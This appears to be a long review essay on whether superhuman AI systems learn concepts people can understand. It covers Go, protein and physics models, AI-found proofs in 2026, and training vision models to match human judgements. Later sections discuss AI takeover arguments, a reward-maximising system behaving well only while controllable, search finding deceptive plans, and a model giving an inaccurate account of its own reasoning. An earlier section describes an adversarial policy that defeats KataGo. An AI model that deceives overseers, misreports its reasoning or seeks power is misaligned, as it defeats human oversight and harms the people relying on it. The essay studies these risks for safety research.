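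*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analyses 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, using a strong program to judge them. The players' moves became markedly better after superhuman programs arrived. Players also tried more moves that had never been recorded, and these were better than earlier novelties. Memorising a program's openings could explain part of the improvement, but nothing in the results suggests that the machines' ideas were too strange to be useful.

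The programs also had a weakness that people don't share. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Human amateurs could easily beat this opponent, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker lets KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small attacking group, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. A strong human player would see the danger. A human expert also learned the attack and used it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

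On ordinary boards, KataGo judges which groups are safe better than any person does. A plausible explanation for the failure is that it never learned the general rule and instead uses an approximation that works for the shapes that come up when strong programs play each other. Its concept of safety would then be a confused one, of the kind Olah expected in the valley, even though the system is well above human level. This is also a reason not to assume that a superhuman system's unusual concepts are always better than ours. Some may be worse, but good enough to win nearly every game in training.

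### Proteins and planets

Scientific models provide a different test, because researchers can compare what the models learn with well-established concepts. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) reviews several cases. One is ESM-2, which learned to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. Each sequence is a string of letters that stand for a protein's building blocks, so the model had no human descriptions to imitate. Researchers using sparse autoencoders have nevertheless found features in it that match known biological concepts, such as binding sites (where other molecules attach) and structural motifs (recurring shapes).

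ESM-2 shares some human concepts even though it is superhuman at its task, which no person can do well by reading a protein's letters. Those concepts help with prediction because evolution tends to preserve features such as binding sites, where a change often stops the protein from working. But researchers usually interpret the model's features by comparing them with what biologists already know. A feature with no known counterpart could be undiscovered biology or an accident of the method, and researchers can find out which only through further experiments on proteins.

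Models of single cells have a poorer record. Posner and colleagues describe an analysis which found that two of them, Geneformer and scGPT, capture which genes tend to be active together but not which genes control which. Such models also did no better than simpler methods at predicting the effects of altering a gene. Two genes can be active together because a third controls both, so a model can predict gene activity in ordinary cells fairly well without the concept of control.

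The clearest mismatch comes from a model of planetary motion by Vafa and colleagues. It accurately predicted where planets would go next but had not learned Newton's law of gravitation, which gives the force between two bodies with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$ as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $G$ is a constant. When the researchers adapted the model to predict forces, its answers fitted no such law, and the formula that described them best varied from one sample of solar systems to another.

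The model may not have needed the concept of force. Johannes Kepler's ellipses predicted the planets' orbits well decades before Newton explained them with gravitation. Newton's law is needed to explain falling apples, tides and comets together, but a model that only has to continue orbits isn't rewarded for doing that. This fits Yamins and Nayebi's argument that harder tasks leave fewer solutions, and it suggests that the breadth of a system's tasks may matter more to which concepts it learns than its accuracy at any one of them. If so, systems that are superhuman at a single task are poor guides to the concepts of a superintelligence.

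### The proofs of 2026

People expected AI systems to develop some of their strangest concepts in mathematics. In November and December 2026, AI systems settled three well-known problems, and the results give early evidence about whether people can follow mathematics at this level.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities that maintain the proof language Lean and its library, reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines and passed several independent checks. At ten seconds a line, a person would need about 24 years of full-time work to read it.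 Five days later there was a version of 76,000 lines, which would take about five weeks to read at the same speed. Michael Rubinstein also checked this version by computer, as he reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

More than 99% of the original text was therefore unnecessary. The length of a machine's first proof is a poor measure of how alien its ideas are, since much of it may be repetition or routine steps that a person would skip. But shortening a proof doesn't always make it easier to understand. Mathematicians shorten proofs by introducing concepts and lemmas, and logicians have shown that removing the lemmas can make a proof astronomically longer. A proof could become shorter because someone found a powerful new concept that readers would then have to learn.

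The invariant subspace problem concerns linear operators, which generalise operations such as rotation and stretching to spaces with infinitely many dimensions. A rotation in ordinary space leaves its axis in place. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every bounded operator on a standard kind of infinite-dimensional space must similarly keep some smaller part of the space within itself. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, explains that Claude constructed an operator that doesn't. Computer proof checkers accepted a formal version of the argument. Anthropic's paper on the problem is only five pages long, so specialists can work through the argument line by line.

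In the third case, people did more to work through the AI's ideas. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast method for finding minimum spanning trees that makes no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Their own role was to verify, simplify and clarify those ideas. They could hardly have simplified them without understanding them.

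When people can restate a result in their own terms, at least one way of reaching it uses concepts they have or can learn. Experts did not need long study of machine concepts to understand the spanning tree method, even though no person had found it in decades of trying. Its ideas were legible to people without matching ones they already had. This is some evidence against a sharp drop in legibility just above human level, at least in mathematics.

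The results that people have understood may not be typical, though. Researchers are more likely to write up ideas they can explain, and models that learned mathematics from human papers have also learned to present their results in a human style. Using Lean also encourages human-like concepts, because its library consists largely of definitions that people chose. To find alien concepts in the long Riemann proof, a reader could look for definitions or lemmas that the proof uses repeatedly but that have no counterpart in the literature.

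Even a clear proof reveals little about how the system found it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added two numbers described carrying the 1, but the model had used another method. A model could likewise write a textbook argument for a result that it reached through different representations. It might also use ordinary mathematical concepts and produce a proof that is unreadable only because it is long. To find out how a model reached a proof, researchers would have to alter its features while it works on the problem and see which steps of the argument change. Only the company that built the model can do this if the model is unreleased, like the one behind the invariant subspace paper.

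## Can shared concepts be trained in, and does safety need them?

As image classifiers became more accurate, they came to rely on parts of pictures that people ignore, and on some measures they matched monkeys' neurons less well. Several research groups have tried to reverse this by training networks to match people. Whether success would make a very capable system safe is a separate dispute, since it could share our concepts and still pursue terrible goals.

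### Training networks to look where people look

One method, which Linsley and colleagues call harmonization, trains a network to classify ImageNet photographs while matching its importance maps as closely as possible to human ones. The human maps come from ClickMe, the game in which players highlight the parts of a picture that identify an object. If players mark a bird's head but the network's answer depends on the branch, training penalizes the network even when it answers "bird".

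Harmonized networks responded to adversarial attacks more like people do, and they predicted the activity of neurons in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex significantly better. Ordinary vision transformers often relied on watermarks and backgrounds, while a harmonized one focused on the object. Modern designs can therefore learn strategies closer to ours if training rewards them. But the maps control only which parts of a picture a network relies on, so the network could still use those parts differently from people.

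### AligNet

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (*Nature*, 2025), Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues describe AligNet, a method for changing how a network groups things. They argue that vision models distinguish well between similar things, such as two dog breeds, but organise broad categories poorly. One standard classifier placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because the pictures had similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

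Human judgements are expensive to collect, so the researchers first built a model of them:

1. Take a strong image network, the teacher, and adjust its representation $x$ of each picture with a linear map, $x' = Wx + b$, until the similarities between pictures predict people's odd-one-out choices in THINGS. The targets are estimated probabilities, so the teacher also learns which questions divide people.
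2. Run the teacher on ImageNet and sort the photographs into clusters.
3. Draw two photographs from one cluster and a third from another, and record the probability that the teacher gives to each of the three possible answers. Repeat this as often as necessary.
4. Retrain a different network, the student, to give the same probabilities.

If $p_c$ is the teacher's probability for answer $c$ and $q_c$ is the student's, training makes this quantity as small as possible, averaged over many sets of three pictures:

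$$\sum_{c=1}^{3} p_c \log \frac{p_c}{q_c} \;+\; \lambda\, \lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2$$

The second term penalises moving the student's weights $\theta$ far from their starting values $\theta_0$, which helps the student keep the fine distinctions it has already learned.

To test the students, the researchers collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people. Some questions showed pictures of three broadly different things, some showed three from one category, and some showed two from one category and one from another. The table shows how often the models chose the same picture as most people. Guessing would match 33.3% of the time.

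| | Before retraining (%) | After retraining (%) | One person with the majority (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36.1 to 57.4 | 65.7 to 68.6 | 61.9 |
| Within one category | 46.0 to 62.9 | 58.9 to 62.9 | 65.9 |
| Across a category boundary | 70.4 to 93.7 | up to 93.2 | 89.2 |

The gain was largest for broad comparisons, where one of the original classifiers did hardly better than guessing. There, all the retrained models matched the majority more often than a typical person does, which is possible because individuals often disagree with the majority. Within a single category, they did no better than a typical person. The retrained models also became uncertain about more of the questions that people took a long time to answer. On broad comparisons, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

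Retraining usually made the models more useful too. When they had to learn new categories from a single example of each, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. So at least in vision, models can match people more closely without performing worse.

The retrained students also became more like each other, as expected of models that learned from the same teacher. Mahner and colleagues ran a better test of convergence, comparing nine AligNet models with a large set of ordinary vision models using their score for how widely models share a dimension. Retraining raised the score for eight of the nine, and the average rose from 0.203 to 0.258. The retrained models also predicted 57.9% of people's odd-one-out choices, up from 48.0%, and better predicted the activity of monkeys'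 neurons.

This fits the idea that people and networks share some structure, so that moving a network towards people also moves it towards other networks. But Mahner and colleagues compared the retrained models only with the originals, and copying a strong network might have raised the scores even without the human judgements. A fairer comparison would include models trained to copy the same teacher network before it was adjusted to match people.

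### Eight categories instead of a thousand

AligNet's largest gains came from broad categories, which a network might be able to learn without human similarity judgements. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained networks from scratch on 2 to 64 categories instead of ImageNet's 1,000.

They made the categories automatically from an existing network's representations of the ImageNet photographs. They found the direction in which the representations varied most and split the photographs at the median along it, which gave two groups. A second split, along the direction with the next most variation, gave four, and a third gave eight. With eight categories, each label carries at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits about a photograph, compared with about 10 bits for 1,000 categories.

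Networks trained on as few as eight categories matched or beat the network trained on 1,000 at reproducing the pattern of similarities in human brain scans and in recordings from monkeys. On people's similarity judgements, they scored higher than every other model in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3.

The categories have to be meaningful. When Mehta and Bonner made the splits from raw pixel values, the networks matched brains less well than an untrained network did. Labels from several source networks worked, as did broad categories from a dictionary-like hierarchy of words. The method therefore relies on what earlier networks or people have learned, but needs very little of it.

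This result fits poorly with Olah's curve. A small network that only learned to sort photographs into a few groups was more human-like on this measure than CLIP, though it can hardly be more capable. This is probably due in part to the measure itself, because most pairs of objects in THINGS belong to different broad groups. A network that separates those groups well can get a high score without distinguishing one dog breed from another.

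### Learning people's reasons

A model can pick the same odd one out as a person but for a different reason. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models that handle both pictures and text the human reason as well as the choice. They began with the 66 dimensions that researchers had derived from people's choices in THINGS. For each set of three objects, they removed one dimension at a time and recalculated the probability of the human choice. They treated the dimension whose removal changed that probability most as the reason. If it was "metallic", for example, a language model wrote a short explanation of how being metallic set one object apart. They then trained three sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open model, to produce the explanation followed by the answer, and mixed in general training data so that the models would not forget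 other skills.

| Model size | MMMU before (%) | MMMU after (%) | MMBench before (%) | MMBench after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 48.4 | 51.6 | 83.0 | 81.4 |
| 8 billion | 50.7 | 54.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
| 30 billion | 53.2 | 57.6 | 87.4 | 83.9 |

The trained models did better than the original models on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with pictures, and slightly worse on MMBench, which tests a broad range of visual skills. The largest loss was 3.6 points. The trained models also had extra general training that the original models did not, so the human judgements may not have caused all of the gain or the loss.

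The trained models agreed with people on 56% to 57% of new odd-one-out questions, more than the original models did. That is about two thirds of the way from guessing to the noise ceiling, and the largest model did not do meaningfully better than the others. The explanations are weaker evidence than they look, because nobody asked the participants for their reasons. Each explanation is a language model's account of a statistical estimate, and a model that learns to write such accounts might still choose its answers by some other method.

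### Can human judgements guide concepts that people lack?

All these methods draw on distinctions that people, or networks trained on human data, already make. This is a problem if a system's most useful concepts are new. Suppose that three surfaces look identical to people, but a system with better sensors can tell that one is made of a different material. People would pick an odd one out at random, so a teacher that matched them perfectly would give each answer a probability of 1/3. If the system gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, the penalty from the first term of AligNet's formula is about 0.51. The system could reduce this penalty to zero by ignoring the difference in material. Muttenthaler and colleagues accept that a perfect match with people may not always be desirable, because human judgement is often flawed or contradictory.

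The penalty on changing the weights partly protects what a network already knows. Engineers could also leave questions on which people are only guessing out of the training data. Human judgements would then anchor the familiar concepts and leave the network free to form others, but would not guide the new ones.

People can sometimes learn a new concept first and judge it afterwards, as the grandmasters did with some of AlphaZero's ideas. It might also be possible to reward concepts for being learnable in general. Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, trained a network on thousands of small sorting tasks without any human similarity judgements. In each task, it saw a sequence of pictures and had to use feedback to work out a hidden rule, such as whether the objects belonged in a kitchen.

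This practice made the picture representations of all four networks that Demircan and colleagues tested better at predicting people's odd-one-out choices. A control network that learned the same tasks, but never had to work out a new rule on the fly, usually improved less. Human concepts may therefore be shaped partly by the constant need to learn new distinctions from a few examples. That pressure could also apply to concepts nobody has yet. However, the researchers took their rules from features of CLIP, which learned from captions written by people, and rules based on textures and object parts worked less well. It is unclear whether the method would keep unfamiliar concepts understandable to people.

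### From alien drives to catastrophe

The case for worrying about all this appears in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), sets out its central argument roughly as follows:

1. Current methods produce AI systems with a complex tangle of strange drives, which happened to lead to well-rewarded behaviour in training.
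2. The world that such a system would most want is one that people would consider basically worthless.
3. A superintelligent system could take over the world and get what it most wants.
4. So if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, it will take over and create a worthless world.

Evolution is the book's main analogy. It selected people for having descendants, but they ended up wanting things like sex and rich food, which used to go along with having descendants. Once people could make condoms and ice cream, the difference between what they wanted and what evolution had selected for became obvious. Similarly, an AI system might behave well until new technology gives it options it never had in training.

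Carlsmith, a philosopher who has since joined Anthropic, has some doubts about the first step. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't have made them want it. A language model, by contrast, learns what people mean by "honesty" early on from human text, so the concept is available when later training shapes its behavior. But a model can have a concept without being motivated by it, and Carlsmith finds it plausible that AI systems' motivations will be alien anyway.

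He calls a motivation human-like if it is built from human-like concepts, whether or not any person has it. A system that wanted to turn everything into what people ordinarily call paperclips would therefore have a human-like motivation. Shared concepts are thus not enough for safety, and the dispute is over whether safety requires them.

### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith grants that an AI system with slightly wrong goals would be disastrous if it pursued them without limit and nobody could stop it. But he thinks developers should aim for something less demanding, a system that follows instructions and rejects any option that involves seizing power. Such a system needs to recognise bad actions reliably, but it doesn't need a perfect idea of the best possible future.

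He compares this to image classification. Adversarial examples show that classifiers recognise cats in a somewhat alien way, yet a good classifier is right about most new photographs of cats. Choosing actions that fit the instructions seems to him much like choosing pictures that contain a cat. If alien concepts are good enough for classifying pictures, they may be good enough for choosing actions.

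Carlsmith makes the same point with an invented concept, "schmonesty", which agrees with honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. An AI system that cares about schmonesty isn't automatically dangerous. Two honest people also disagree about odd cases, and we can still trust both. A catastrophe would require the two concepts to differ in a situation the system actually encounters, and the difference to lead it to seek power. He thinks the book shows only that an alien system would behave strangely in some situation.

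That criticism of the argument's logic seems right, but it leaves open how often the dangerous cases would come up. A classifier that mislabels one photograph in a hundred is still useful, but Carlsmith agrees that standards must be "radically higher" for systems that could destroy the world. A classifier also doesn't try to mislead anyone about how it will behave later. One commenter on the essay objected that a system bent on maximising its reward would behave well while people could control it, so its good record would reveal little about what it would do once they couldn't. Carlsmith treats such deception as a separate problem that developers would have to solve before relying on tests of this kind.

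He is optimistic mainly about systems of intermediate ability, which could help with the research needed to make stronger ones safe. About relying on superintelligences with alien drives, he writes that "we should be trying extremely hard not to bet on it".

### What strong search does to similar concepts

An audience member at a talk Joe Carlsmith gave in December 2025 raised another weakness in the comparison with classifiers. A classifier labels the pictures it is given, but a more capable system may search a huge number of possible plans for the best one. Searching hard tends to turn up the strange options where two similar concepts differ. The questioner thought this also applied to people, who may agree about everyday choices but disagree sharply about the most extreme options.

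Suppose a system searches a million business plans for the most profitable one. Ten thousand of them involve deceiving someone, and each of these would earn more than any honest plan. The system rejects plans that are not "schmonest", which rules out 99.9% of the deceptive ones and leaves ten. If it considered only ten random plans from the original million, the chance that they included one of the remaining deceptive plans would be about 1 in 10,000. If it considered all million and chose the most profitable one that passed, it would certainly choose a deceptive one. The concept is equally accurate in both cases, and only the number of plans considered differs.

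Carlsmith accepted that intense search is a reason to worry about how systems will behave in new situations, but he argued that it matters what the system searches for. Finding the possible picture that a network rates most cat-like tests its concept of a cat far more severely than recognising an unusual cat does. He hopes honesty can work as a filter, as it does for a person who refuses to lie but doesn't constantly search for the most honest possible action.

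The example of the business plans shows the limits of that answer, because honesty is only a filter there and a search still finds plans that get past it. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem, which AI safety researchers call the nearest unblocked neighbour. A system that can't use one route to its goal looks for the closest route still open. Even a perfectly human concept of honesty wouldn't solve this, since a system might find a harmful plan that involves no lies. Carlsmith suggests limiting the options a system has, and testing it thoroughly at a fixed level of ability before making it more capable. He also points out that nobody has shown that small errors in a system's constraints would usually lead it to seize power rather than do something merely odd.

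Evidence from existing systems suggests that search is a serious threat to shared concepts. An adversarial attack searches for pictures where a network's concept differs from ours, and it nearly always succeeds against ordinary classifiers. KataGo predicted which stones were safe better than any person in normal play, but lost almost every game to an opponent trained to find its mistakes. An outsider ran the search in these cases, but a system searching for ways to reach its own goal could also find cases where its concepts don't match ours, without anyone intending it.

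### Translating what a system knows

People could catch some of these failures if they could extract the information a system has about its own plans. For example, an AI system might run a city's waterworks and predict the reading of every sensor. Engineers train it to answer "Is the water safe to drink?" using past cases in which they know the answer. At least two methods would fit those cases. The system could look up the condition of the water in its own model of the world and translate that into the engineers' terms, or it could predict what an engineer would conclude from the readings. If a poison gets past the sensors, the first method gives "no" and the second gives "yes", but nothing in the training favours the first.

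The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, made this problem well known in 2021 under the name "eliciting latent knowledge". It is harder when the system's ontology differs from ours. If the system has a feature for "safe to drink", the translation is short. If it represents the water only as thousands of chemical concentrations and reactions, the translation could be so complicated that predicting the engineer is easier to learn. Carlsmith describes a related danger. A system might learn a concept such as lying in terms of one picture of the world, then adopt a better picture in which the old definition no longer picks out the right things.

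Training a network to match human judgements could help by giving it a feature close to the human concept, which would make it simpler to translate between the network's concepts and ours. But it could also make matters worse, because the network can match those judgements by learning to predict what people will say, including their mistakes. Odd-one-out choices about things like dogs and canoes can't show which of these the network has learned. To find out, researchers would need cases where people are wrong and somebody knows the right answer.

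### Overseers with AI assistance

One proposed remedy is to give AI helpers to the people who check a system. A helper could search the waterworks' records, find a chemical that the sensors can't detect and explain why it matters. The engineers would then need to understand only that explanation, not the system's whole model of the water. Carlsmith hopes such help will let people keep judging and training systems whose work they couldn't assess unaided. The systems would then have less need to carry over good behaviour from easy tasks to very different ones.

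The helper has to translate too, so the same problem arises unless people can check its explanations or have some other reason to trust it. Convergence also makes it hard to choose a helper. One with concepts similar to the system's will understand it more easily, but is also more likely to share its errors. A helper with different training might catch more mistakes, though it could also misread what the system is doing.

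### New words for machine concepts

The other remedy is to extend human vocabulary. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed in 2025 that people and language models could share new words for concepts that existing words describe poorly. Engineers can add a word to a model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent it until the word reliably produces the behaviour they want. A new word could also label something the model already distinguishes but people have to learn from examples.

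People and a model can use the same word with different meanings. The feature labelled "references to coffee", for example, responded to the letters "coff". A similar misunderstanding about a new word could go unnoticed for longer, because nobody would have an older meaning to check it against. People would have to test whether they and the model apply the word to the same new cases, and whether altering the corresponding feature changes the model's conclusions as the word's meaning implies.

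It would also help to know where people lack a concept. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, look for contradictions among the concepts people already have. They imagine a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and describes every place by its distances from the North and South Poles. The traveller expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But both distances are shorter deep below the surface of a round Earth, and the traveller has no concept of depth to explain this.

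Their test compares two known concepts, $r$ and $l$, with a feature $j$ that a sparse autoencoder finds in the model. Let $Z_{rl}$ be the similarity between the two known concepts, and $S_{rj}$ and $S_{lj}$ their similarities to the feature. The three are in conflict, or "frustrated", if

$$\operatorname{sign}(Z_{rl}) \ne \operatorname{sign}(S_{rj}\, S_{lj})$$

The two distances oppose each other, so $Z_{rl}$ is negative. Depth shortens both, so $S_{rj}$ and $S_{lj}$ are both negative. Their product is therefore positive, the opposite sign to $Z_{rl}$, which reveals the conflict. In 50 simulations of each kind of world, the average conflict was significantly higher on a round Earth than on a flat one. The difference was significant only when the researchers gave more weight to the directions that affected the model's answer, not when they used ordinary similarity scores.

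The test would also miss an alien concept that was useful to a system but unrelated to the concepts people already have. On the flat Earth in these simulations, depth still mattered for the model's task of finding a buried treasure, but it had no connection with either distance and so produced no conflict.
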